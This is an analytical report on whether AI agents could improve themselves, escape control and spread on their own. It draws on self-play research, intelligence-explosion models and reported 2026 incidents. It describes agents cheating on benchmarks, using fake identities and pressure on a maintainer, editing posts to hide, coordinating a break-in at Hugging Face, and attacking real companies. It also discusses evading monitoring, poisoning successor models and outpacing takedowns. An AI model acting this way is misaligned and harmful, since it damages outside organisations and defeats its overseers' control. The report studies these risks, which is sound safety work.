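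*RSI-Master* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of agents running the open-weight model Kimi K3. Some ran experiments, others reviewed the evidence, and a main agent decided what to try next. The team raised a 4-billion-weight model's score from 28.1 to 54.5 percent. The developers' version scored 66.5 percent, so the agents closed about 69 percent of the gap. These scores are plain averages for one base model, so they aren't comparable with the table. The agents' version of a 35-billion-weight model scored higher than the developers' version on a coding benchmark (41.2 against 37.4 percent) but lower on competition mathematics (73.3 against 83.3 percent).

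Each PostTrainBench attempt costs up to about $30 for the GPU. Using Opus 4.6 adds $21 to $27 in tokens, bringing the total to about $55, or nearly five days of the small-model agent's upkeep. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) points out that measuring each proposed change requires a full training run, while most self-improving agents rely on much cheaper feedback. Eighty attempts, the number of rounds in the Darwin Gödel Machine's run, would cost about $4,400 and take 33 days on one GPU. Training a larger model would cost more.

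Agents also cheat at this work. In Du and colleagues' tests, 32.9 percent of the experiments submitted by agents in OpenAI's Codex scaffold involved some kind of cheating. The checker flagged Opus 4.6 in 12 of 84 runs, mostly for using test questions as training data. An agent that cheated this way while working for itself would mislead itself into switching to a model that had merely memorised the test.

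Small models can learn to train other models. Gao and colleagues turned research papers and existing tests into 281 training tasks, had leading models attempt them, and kept 324 good sessions. Training Qwen3.6-35B on these sessions raised its PostTrainBench score from 13.1 to 30.0 percent, about level with the much larger GLM-5.2. A model that fits on a gaming graphics card can therefore train other models fairly well. But Qwen learned from stronger models' work, and the models it trained had at most 4 billion weights. Gao and colleagues did not test whether it could improve itself.

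### Practising on self-made problems

An agent that lacks training data can make its own. In a method called self-play, one copy of the model sets problems, another tries to solve them, and a program checks the answers. This works because checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. A model that solves a certain kind of problem one time in ten has a 57 percent chance of finding at least one correct solution in eight independent tries. The program picks out the correct solutions, and training on them makes the model more likely to write similar ones.

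The checker has to be very accurate. If it accepts every correct answer but also 10 percent of the wrong ones, then 47 percent of the answers it accepts in this example are wrong. For problems the model solves only one time in a hundred, the figure rises to 91 percent. An inaccurate checker therefore does the most damage on hard problems, where the model has the most to learn.

Mathematical proofs suit this method because a program can check every step. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7 billion weights on 3,323 mathematical statements to prove. For each statement the model had not yet proved, a second copy of it wrote a related but easier problem. After 200 rounds, the model had proved more of the statements than a model with 671 billion weights did in four tries at each. The comparison favors the small model, which had about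 1,600 tries at each statement during training and got credit if any of them worked.

Bailey and colleagues say earlier self-play systems levelled off because the copy of the model that set the problems learned to earn its reward by making them needlessly complicated. They added a third copy to judge whether each problem was clear and relevant. Without it, more than 80 percent of the new problems came to have convoluted "either-or" conclusions. The judge prevented this, but the curve fitted to the results still flattened out, at a level 7 percent higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning. People also had to read the problems from a long trial run and adjust the judge's instructions to penalise the flaws they found.

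The main experiment generated more than six billion tokens. A gaming graphics card generating 1,000 tokens per second would take 69 days to produce that many and would cost about $670 to rent, not counting any training.

Self-play can also fail completely. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, describes collapse as the default when bad data gets into the training set or the reward loses its connection to reality. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) reports that the share of bad problems getting past the filter determines whether a system collapses. In *PhysEvolve* (2026), a simple self-play system received partial credit for physics predictions that were nearly right. It learned to give safe, middling answers, and on one type of task it averaged a reward of 0.37 out of 1 without getting a single answer exactly right in 100 rounds.

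Even successful training may mostly make a model more consistent. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites evidence that reinforcement learning mainly strengthens lines of reasoning the base model could already produce. This suggests a limit to what a model can learn by training itself, though greater consistency would still help an agent with long tasks, which depend on reliability.

Self-play, like changes to the scaffold, helps mainly with technical work such as programming. To practise selling, an agent could use its own model to judge imagined sales conversations, but the judgements would be limited by what the model had already learned about customers.

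### Switching to someone else's model

During PostTrainBench, Kimi K2.5 gave up on training one model after every attempt produced garbage, and submitted the developers' post-trained version instead. The rules forbade this, but using the developers' version would be a sensible choice for an agent with no owner. A version of Qwen3.6-35B small enough to run on a gaming graphics card takes less than three minutes to download over a one-gigabit connection. The agent would get better post-training than it could do itself, along with pretraining it could not afford.

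New open models are usually not far behind the leading closed ones. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites a May 2026 estimate that the gap was four months. But the best open models are large, so an agent running on a gaming graphics card has to wait for a good small one.

A new model may not work as well with a scaffold tuned for the old one, but switching models doesn't have to erase what an agent has learned. *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) studied agents that keep improving their scaffolds after a change of model or benchmark. Keeping a record of earlier improvements, as well as the improved scaffold, helped in nine of ten runs on coding tasks, by 2.4 points on average.

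Switching to a better published model is the most practical route and probably gives the largest gains. It is not self-improvement in the sense that worries people, because a laboratory made the progress. The agent improves only while developers keep publishing better weights that fit its hardware. Its competitors and the people trying to shut it down can use the same models, so switching helps it keep up with them without giving it an advantage.

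### Whether its goals would survive

An agent's goals are partly written in its scaffold and partly trained into its weights. The written part carries over when the agent switches models, but the new model may act on it differently. In Palisade's tests, Opus 4.6 usually followed an instruction that GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time. If an agent instructed to spread switched to a more capable model, the new model might refuse to continue.

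The agent could test a new model before switching, but it might miss rare differences. If the new model would abandon the goal in 1 percent of situations, 50 random tests would have a 61 percent chance of missing this. Further training carries a similar risk. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) reviews evidence that self-improvement can damage skills other than the one being trained, including how well a model follows instructions.

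If the goal comes from the weights, replacing them could remove it. An agent that cared about such a goal would have a reason to keep its current model, or to train the goal into its successor before switching. AI developers face the same problem when they try to make each new model share their intentions, and they haven't reliably solved it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected* (2026), Anthropic has warned that rare misalignment could compound as models build their successors, and has suggested that a capable, well-aligned model might choose to halt its own development.

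### The argument for runaway improvement

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. The argument doesn't establish how large each improvement would be. If each were half the size of the one before, the total improvement would never exceed twice the first.

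Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives a more recent version, in which the outcome depends on whether feedback can overcome diminishing returns. Software efficiency is the amount of AI work that a given amount of compute can do. If each doubling of total research effort, counted from the beginning of the field, yields r doublings of efficiency, then

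efficiency ∝ (total research effort)^r

Once AI does all the research, higher efficiency also increases the amount of research, because the same processors can run more AI researchers. In the simplest version of the model, each doubling of total research effort takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before. The table uses an assumed 12 months for the first doubling.

| r | Months for each of the first five doublings of effort | Total time | Gain in efficiency |
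|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 17, 24, 34, 48 | 11.2 years | 5.7 times |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 5 years | 32 times |
| 1.5 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 | 2.8 years | 181 times |

When r is below 1, progress slows but never stops. When r is 1.5, doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months. That is physically impossible, so the formula has to fail at some point, but a great deal of progress could happen before it does.

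Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for language models, computer vision and reinforcement learning, using the number of published papers to measure research effort. Chan and colleagues put the central estimates at 1.2 to 1.9, and calculate that if r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be advancing ten times faster than today within about a year and a half.

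Ho and Whitfill also tried a different measure, based on OpenAI's staff and computing budget. They estimated that efficiency grew at a rate of 1.1 a year, compute at 1.3 and staff at 0.85, and that compute accounted for about two thirds of the research input. These numbers give

r ≈ 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

which is just below the threshold.

Both measures leave out the limited supply of compute for experiments. An AI doing research needs compute to run experiments as well as to think, and better software doesn't supply more processors. If compute for experiments stays fixed and accounts for two thirds of the research input, only the remaining third can grow. Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r then fall to a third of their value, between about 0.3 and 0.6, and progress slows.

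The argument therefore depends on how far extra thinking can replace experiments. In their baseline analysis, Whitfill and Wu (*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, 2025) found that it could replace them fairly easily. But Chan and colleagues note that the same data support the opposite conclusion if useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, and nobody yet knows whether they do.

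Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, adds a second condition, that AI must take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough. Running more AI researchers doesn't help much if they can't do some essential part of the work. Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for this growth in capability and 1.07 for efficiency, and both have to stay above 1 for an explosion. The 95 percent intervals are wide, at 0.60 to 8.22 for capability and 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency. An explosion occurred in 49 percent of simulations, but the model leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments.

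The data are also weak. Existing estimates of how fast efficiency improves differ by a factor of ten, and Tadepalli found that this uncertainty matters more than all the others combined. Estimates that measure research by counting papers miss ideas borrowed from other fields. Ho and Whitfill also point out that economists developed the underlying model for economies where research grows by a few percent a year, while an explosion would multiply it many times over. A million extra researchers would still have to wait for experiments to finish. An r above 1 is plausible, but none of these estimates is precise enough to confirm it or rule it out.

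### AI research inside the laboratories

Laboratories report that AI already does much of their work. In *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June 2026, Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to its main codebase in May. Anthropic's engineers were adding eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021 to 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Claude's success rate on the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks had risen by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 percent.

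Anthropic also asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times faster in April 2026. In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Goldstein (2026) takes this to mean that Claude could run its own code 52 times faster, but the figure comes from a test task and doesn't mean Anthropic trains its models 52 times faster.

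The amount of code is also a poor measure of research progress, since code can increase eightfold while useful ideas increase far less. The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision is more informative, and Chan and colleagues report that it rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. They conclude that automation has not yet triggered an explosion but is probably getting close. They note that GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

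METR reviewed Anthropic's earlier risk report, from February 2026, which concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR found the evidence inadequate because the staff survey was too small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". The report also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because other evidence, including its own tests, indicated that Opus 4.6 couldn't do the research. Anthropic has since released much stronger models, so METR's conclusion is weak evidence about the risk today.

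### Why a small agent is different

A laboratory and an agent with a rented server could have the same r and get very different results, because r measures how much software improves when total research effort doubles. Suppose everything publicly known about AI software took a million researcher-years to discover. An agent running 100 copies, each as good as a human researcher, would add 100 researcher-years in a year, or 0.01 percent of the total. With r at 1.5, software efficiency would rise by about 0.015 percent. At that pace, the first doubling of total effort would take thousands of years.

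Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, one leading developer's compute could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. In the example above, a million such researchers would double the total in about a year. A runaway process is therefore far more plausible inside a large laboratory than on a few rented processors.

A small agent could probably do more in a neglected area than the example implies. If nobody has tuned a model for a particular kind of work, the agent may find large gains quickly, as the function-calling result suggests. Those gains would make it better at that work but not much better at AI research.

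A small agent also can't test ideas at a useful scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of measured software progress may come from better data and from a few methods that help more as training runs get larger. An agent with one server can read about such methods but can't benefit much from them or discover new ones. Laboratories also have private data, records of past experiments, and people who notice when a promising result is wrong. Even the more autonomous systems described above relied on researchers to design their tests and filter out bad data.

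### Stealing or joining a larger effort

An agent might try to get these resources from someone else. Chan and colleagues warn that more capable agents could form lasting networks outside their operators' systems, and cite the agents that broke into Hugging Face as an early sign of the danger. Such a network might control many processors, but it would have trouble using them to train a large model.

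Processors training one model together have to keep exchanging updates to its weights. At two bytes per weight, a full set of updates for a model with 30 billion weights is 60 GB. Sending it takes about a second over a 400-gigabit data-centre link but 80 minutes over a 100-megabit home connection. Some training methods exchange updates less often, which makes scattered machines more useful. Self-play is easier to split across machines, because each computer can write and check its own solutions.

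An agent would improve itself much more by stealing the weights of a leading closed model than it could through its own research. But even if it got past the developer's defences and found enough servers to run the model, it would still lack the developer's means of building the next one.

An agent working inside a laboratory has some of the means to improve or replace its own model. To run its own research programme, it would have to start large training jobs and keep staff from asking what they were for. METR judged that agents in early 2026 could not have hidden a sizeable unauthorised deployment from an active investigation. An agent could instead try to influence the models the laboratory is already training, which Chan and colleagues describe as "poisoning" the development of successors. This would take little extra compute, but the agent would have to keep the same goal across many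 sessions, and the change would have to survive the laboratory's tests. The new model would still start out on the laboratory's servers, where staff could shut it down.

A company, criminal group or government could also let an agent use a data centre. This would remove most of the technical obstacles, and the agent might then contribute to rapid improvement. But the agent would depend on a sponsor who could cut off its power, and investigators can find a data centre much more easily than a single rented graphics card.

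## What agents have done on the open internet so far

Some people have deliberately released agents on the open internet to see what they would do. These agents kept going for weeks or months but gained very little. In other cases, agents taking a test have reached real companies and people without permission. Those agents got into companies' systems within days, but somebody else paid for their compute throughout.

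### Agents released on purpose

In April 2023, an anonymous programmer gave AutoGPT a list of goals that included destroying humanity and becoming immortal. The programmer named the agent ChaosGPT, paid for its model, gave it a Twitter account and let it act without asking for approval. It searched the web for powerful weapons, posted about them, and tried to recruit a second AI agent, which refused. ChaosGPT attracted thousands of followers but gained nothing else, and Twitter suspended the account within weeks. The case is mainly of historical interest because the models of the time were far too weak to pursue such goals.

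AI Digest, a group that makes public demonstrations of AI, has run a longer experiment called the AI Village. It opened in April 2025 with four agents, which each had their own computer and talked to each other in a public chat. AI Digest paid for the models and set the goals. The first goal was to raise money for charity, and the agents raised about $2,000 in a month, with advice from visitors to the site. None of that money went towards running the agents. In December 2025, agents told to do kind things for people sent unsolicited emails to well-known programmers, at least one of whom was furious. AI Digest then told the agents to stop emailing strangers. The village was still running at the end of that year.

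Many more people have released agents using OpenClaw, the open-source scaffold. Moltbook, the social network for agents, opened in January 2026 and soon claimed to have 1.5 million agents. The security company Wiz found that only about 17,000 people owned these agents, an average of 88 each, and that people could pose as agents in posts. The owners paid for the models and could switch their agents off, so Moltbook's size is poor evidence of how many agents were running unattended.

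In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the widely used charting program Matplotlib, rejected a code change offered by an OpenClaw agent. The agent then published a blog post attacking Shambaugh's motives. Its anonymous owner later described it as a social experiment with very little supervision. An agent can evidently cause trouble for someone without having money or computers of its own.

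### Six agents that had to earn their keep

OpenLife is the most informative of these releases because its agents had to earn money to keep running. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) describes six agents that the team, based in Japan, released in late March 2026. The team built them on OpenClaw and gave them no task except to persist. Each model call drew on a budget that started at $600, and an agent that spent it all would count as dead. Five of the agents used hosted models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the sixth used an open-weight model with 26 billion parameters.

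At first, the agents spent most of each day's budget on waking up and going back to sleep, because a program woke them every five minutes. When they tried to earn money, they posted large amounts of writing that few people read and that one critic dismissed as slop. Websites blocked their attempts to charge for things, and logins failed. None earned enough to keep going before the money ran out, so from 9 May the team kept them running with an allowance of $15 a day.

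The first income came in mid-June, when a stranger paid $5 for a short book that an agent called sami had made from its essays. At $15 a day, that covered eight hours. The experiment, then about 12 weeks old, was still running on the allowance.

People also did much of the work that an independent agent would have to do for itself. They created accounts, repaired failures and made changes the agents asked for. Masumori and colleagues attribute much of this need for help to sign-up checks designed for human users, and the lack of income partly to the agents' own limitations. They write that a model that competently solves assigned problems is much weaker at finding and solving the problems its continued operation depends on.

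A lack of inclination to survive doesn't fully explain this result. OpenClaw's standard instructions told agents not to pursue self-preservation, replication or resources. In late April the team deleted that instruction and told the agents they were a form of artificial life. The agents then did much more on their own initiative, but they still didn't earn a living. The team didn't see any of them seize resources or try to escape, but people were watching and could stop them at any time.

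OpenLife is fairly strong evidence that a typical agent of spring 2026 could not support itself honestly, but it is weaker evidence about the best agents now. Claude Fable 5.2 completes far more freelance work than earlier models, and an agent with that ability might have sold more than one book. It would also need to be more careful than one OpenLife agent, which accepted a key from an unsolicited email and ran a command with it before checking who had sent it.

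### AISI's test in July 2026

AISI tested seven models in 122 runs, asking agents to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. It deliberately gave the agents internet access and turned off the filters that normally block hacking. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

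Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21 percent, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35, or 3 percent. The runs weren't independent, because one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered returning under another name. The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public, also suspicious, opened the code only in a secure environment built for such files.

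On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine and stopped every run within an hour. GitHub, where the agent had approached the maintainer, helped remove what the agent had left. AISI has found no real-world harm, but it warns that several cases came close and that avoiding harm depended on people being vigilant. It has since searched about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

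AISI accepts that its choices contributed. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led them to believe the challenge had no legitimate solution. But agents also went outside the challenge in runs where they had everything they needed to solve it legitimately. AISI doesn't yet know when the agents understood they were dealing with real people.

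### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

The July break-in at Hugging Face was much larger. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes it mainly to an unreleased research model. Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5 percent of the activity. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which they attack flawed software to retrieve a hidden answer. They were supposed to work separately, without internet access.

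Agents started leaving each other messages during training in May. By 4 July they were so active that they caused an outage in one of OpenAI's internal services. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which erased the agents' message board, but the agents had set up another by 8 July. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used a shared board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, reports in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) that the main board held more than 70,000 messages and files.

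The agents divided up the work, with some looking for weaknesses, some for credentials, and others coordinating. This is roughly what they reached:

- On 9 July, an agent took control of an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud company.
- On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that people had accidentally left exposed on the internet, and shared them with the others.
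- From 11 July, agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face servers and took full control of at least one. They got some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform.
- By 19 July, agents had full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

Hugging Face's automated monitoring flagged the intrusion. The company used AI agents to analyse an attack log of more than 17,000 events, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It disclosed the attack on 16 July, before anyone had connected it to OpenAI. Three days later, an alert at OpenAI led staff to investigate and start shutting down the test runs. They traced the attack to their own agents on 20 July. In late May, an internal team had noticed an agent using a message board and getting unauthorised internet access, but the people handling the July outage didn't realise how significant this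 was.

The agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to find out how the scoring worked. Most already had the right answer through cheating, but they wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had got it. OpenAI's version of the program made no such check, so the break-in didn't improve their scores. Early reports mistakenly said the agents were stealing answers, and Cotra first assumed the same.

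The investigators, from METR and Redwood Research, had about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). It is therefore unknown how many agents took part before and after those dates, and the account of what happened inside OpenAI's systems after 13 July comes from OpenAI itself.

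### Anthropic's incidents and similar cases

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs, across three incidents, in which Claude gained access to real organisations' systems. That rate, about one run in 23,500, can't be compared directly with the much higher rate in AISI's test, because AISI gave its agents internet access on purpose, while Anthropic was searching for runs in which a mistake had left it available.

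In each incident, the instructions incorrectly stated that Claude was in a simulation with no internet access. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose website had the same name as the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. In all four runs, it recognised that the company was real and continued the attack.

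The second incident began with the attempt described earlier, in which Mythos 5 tried to register with a public library of Python software. Once registered, it uploaded a malicious package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. The library's defences removed the package after about an hour. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be wrong, but it then persuaded itself that everything was simulated, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.

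In the third incident, an unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped by itself when it determined that the company was unrelated to the test.

The earliest of these incidents happened in April, but Anthropic didn't find them until late July. Neither of the two organisations it had contacted by then had noticed anything. A later Anthropic document covers a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, according to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*.

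Other companies have reported similar cases. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* describes one at Meta, where a testing error gave a model internet access and it exploited a weakness at another company. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, used an accidental internet connection to look up a test's answers, according to Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026). The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents of agents misbehaving, though not all of them involved outsiders.

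### What the agents gained

The table compares the four best-documented cases. "None reported" means the published accounts don't mention a gain, though there may have been one.

| | OpenLife | AISI's test | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic's three incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | People created them | Several fake identities on GitHub | Access to existing users' accounts | An email account and one with the Python library |
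| Credentials | One key from a stranger's email | None reported | 14 from users, then Hugging Face's own | Taken from real organisations |
| Compute | The researchers supplied it | None reported | Control of dozens of Hugging Face servers and an OpenAI research cluster | Malicious code ran on 15 outside systems |
| Money | $5, besides the allowance | None reported | None reported | Tried to get some and failed |
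| Lasting presence | 12 weeks by mid-June, on the allowance | Accounts that later agents reused | Days inside outside systems, until people intervened | A package that stayed online for about an hour |
| Own weights | No copying reported | None reported | None reported | Not taken |

Credentials and access to computers were the easiest things for these agents to get. Some methods were sophisticated, but Anthropic's models relied on basic ones, such as exploiting weak passwords. This seriously weakens the argument that ordinary obstacles, such as identity checks, would stop a runaway agent.

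Controlling a server is still far from running on it, and none of the accounts describes an agent running its own model on a machine it had broken into. The model behind the Hugging Face attack stayed on OpenAI's processors. By sharing their work, the agents also pooled the computing budgets of hundreds of separate test runs. An independent group of agents would have had to find that compute itself.

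The agents in these tests also didn't need money, so its absence from the table doesn't show that they couldn't have stolen any. Mythos 5 looked for money only to pay for a phone number, and then managed without the number. OpenLife's agents did need money, but they used weaker models and tried to earn it legally. There is no public case of a highly capable agent breaking into computers to keep itself running.

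### Did they do as they were told?

Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She thinks the greater danger is that people might deliberately give agents the tools to cause harm. *‘Going rogue’* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, who takes the same view of Anthropic's incidents and adds that talk of machines going rogue makes them harder to control.

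This reading explains much of the agents' behavior. Anthropic saw no evidence that Claude was pursuing a goal of its own, and in each incident Claude kept working on the test it had been given. OpenAI's agents were mostly stuck on problems they couldn't solve. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

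OpenAI later found that the model's tendency to attack infrastructure also depended on its set-up, falling more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual scaffold and instructions. This is reassuring about ChatGPT but less so about an agent with no owner, which would run with whatever scaffold and instructions someone had chosen for it.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, is more worried that agents at several companies kept choosing methods nobody had authorised. He told Scientific American that the companies have billions of dollars' worth of reasons to prevent this and still can't. His reading better explains what the agents did when they had a choice. AISI's agents sometimes deceived people even though a proper solution was available. Some of OpenAI's agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised, then did it anyway. Others on the same message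 board called it unethical and refused to take part, so the task did not force agents to behave this way.

Some of OpenAI's agents also stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. Others risked failing their own test so that the rest could learn something. This is hard to describe as simply following instructions, even if every agent started out trying to get a good score.

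Seth's argument was about Claude, and it is strongest there. Anthropic had told Claude that nothing outside the test was real, so attacking whatever it found was a reasonable mistake until the evidence clearly showed otherwise. The argument is much weaker for OpenAI's agents, which had to get past restrictions to reach the internet. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people had lumped together different kinds of failures, and that a lack of monitoring was common to them.

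On 30 July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models. A month later, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also blamed the models for explaining away evidence that their targets were real and for being willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

Training may connect the two explanations. Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control* suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may have accidentally trained their models to get better at hacking. Anthropic tested a related idea by training a model on 80 tasks that it could pass by cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other companies' systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave as much. So an agent may take things nobody gave it because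 training rewarded it for similar behaviour.

Cotra draws the most alarming conclusion, writing that the Hugging Face attack feels more than halfway to an AI takeover compared with the cheating known six months earlier. Cotra expects that by about the end of February 2027, leading agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. Such agents would not need to earn money or rent servers, because the company would keep supplying compute and better models.

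That forecast goes well beyond what happened in July. Greenblatt reports that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people and were mostly trying to fool the scoring program. Cotra answers that the agents could easily have hidden from investigators if they had cared to, since the two kinds of deception use similar methods. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. But its investigators had refined that monitoring using what they learned from this attack, and agents trying to hide from people would be a harder test.

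## Spreading faster than copies are removed

An agent that keeps one copy running for years has survived, but it hasn't spread. To spread, its copies have to set up new ones faster than people shut the old ones down. Qu and colleagues write this condition as

λ_spawn > λ_takedown

As long as AI agents create new working copies of themselves faster than defenders remove existing ones, shutting down any particular copy won't end the population.

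### How fast the numbers change

Qu and colleagues stop at the inequality, but a standard formula from population biology shows how much the gap between the two rates matters. Let b be the number of new working copies that each copy makes per day, and d the takedown rate, meaning the share of running copies that people remove each day. A population that starts with N₀ copies then has

N = N₀ × e^((b − d)t)

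copies after t days. It doubles every 0.693 / (b − d) days if b is larger than d, and a copy lasts 1/d days on average.

Suppose the population would double every five days if nobody removed any copies. Zhou and Freeman expected a replicator on cheap devices to take days to double. Then b is 0.693 / 5, or about 0.139 a day, so each copy makes a new one about every 7.2 days. The population grows if copies last longer than that on average and shrinks if they last less time. The table starts with 100 copies.

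| Average life of a copy | Takedown rate per day | Change in numbers | Copies after 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 33% | Halve every 3.6 days | None |
| 7 days | 14% | Halve about every 5 months | 68 |
| 14 days | 7% | Double about every 10 days | 42,000 |
| 30 days | 3% | Double about every 6.6 days | 1.3 million |

Defenders therefore don't need to find every copy at once. If they cut a copy's average life from 14 days to 7, a population that was doubling every ten days starts to shrink.

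Chance also matters while there are few copies. In the simplest random version of this process, the descendants of a single copy all die out with probability d/b, even when conditions favour growth. With a 14-day life, that probability is about 52 percent for one starting copy but only about 0.1 percent for ten, so removing a few copies early can have far more effect than removing the same number later.

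The experiments on copying give only a rough idea of b. In Palisade's chain across four countries, making each copy took about 54 minutes. At that pace a population would double in under 40 minutes, but Palisade had supplied a suitable server each time. If each copy instead found one such server a week and succeeded on a third of them, b would fall to 0.048 a day, and copies would have to last 21 days on average to keep their numbers steady. The speed of installation would hardly matter in this case, because the agent would spend nearly all its time looking for servers.

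### Why growth slows down

The formula treats b and d as constant, which is realistic only at the start, because a spreading agent uses up the easy targets. In January 2003 the Slammer worm, which exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software, doubled its numbers every 8.5 seconds at first. Within ten minutes it had reached about 90 percent of the roughly 75,000 vulnerable machines.

If only K machines can host a copy, a common adjustment replaces b with b × (1 − N/K), since a growing share of targets already have one. The population then levels off at

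N = K × (1 − d/b)

With 10,000 suitable machines and a 14-day life, that is about 4,850 copies. Doubling the takedown rate would make d exceed b, and the population would die out. Owners who fix the weakness when they remove a copy also reduce K. The limit is much tighter for agents that need servers with large GPUs than for any that could run on home devices.

Copies that pay their own costs also compete with each other for income. If each copy needs $11.60 a day, the small-model budget from earlier, a market that paid agents $10,000 a day in total could support about 860 copies. Copies that run on hijacked machines avoid this limit, but every hijacking gives another owner a chance to notice.

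Defenders can also learn from the copies they catch. Copies of one agent share software and behaviour, so a security team that captures one may be able to recognise the rest. The takedown rate would then rise as the population grew and more people came across it. An agent could respond by changing its methods, and Qu and colleagues make this kind of adaptation the final level of independence. But as shown earlier, learning from bans is slow, and the agent loses an account or a machine each time.

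The formula also assumes that people remove copies one by one, but a hosting company could delete a thousand in an afternoon if they shared an account. Copies can also depend on shared money. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements, in which each copy has its own wallet, all copies share one that the developer set up, or each keeps a private wallet and pays part of its surplus into one shared with the developer. They expect the arrangements that pay the developer to appear first, because those give someone a reason to release the agent. If all copies share a single wallet, the developer can hold back the whole population by withdrawing the money. Investigators who found the developer might be able to do the same, so early populations may be easier to stop than the formula implies.

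### How long malware has lasted

Nobody has had to remove a self-sustaining population of agents, so the nearest evidence comes from ordinary malware, and it is not very encouraging. The Conficker worm appeared in late 2008 and infected millions of Windows computers. Security companies and internet registries worked together to block the web addresses it used to receive instructions, which left its creators with little control over it, but hundreds of thousands of computers still had the worm years later. In January 2021, police in several countries took over the servers of Emotet, a botnet that criminals used to deliver other malware, but it was back by November.

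Conficker lasted because many owners never cleaned their computers, although defenders had made it almost useless. Emotet came back because people rebuilt it. To come back, an agent with no owner would have to do the rebuilding itself or have a copy that the police had missed.

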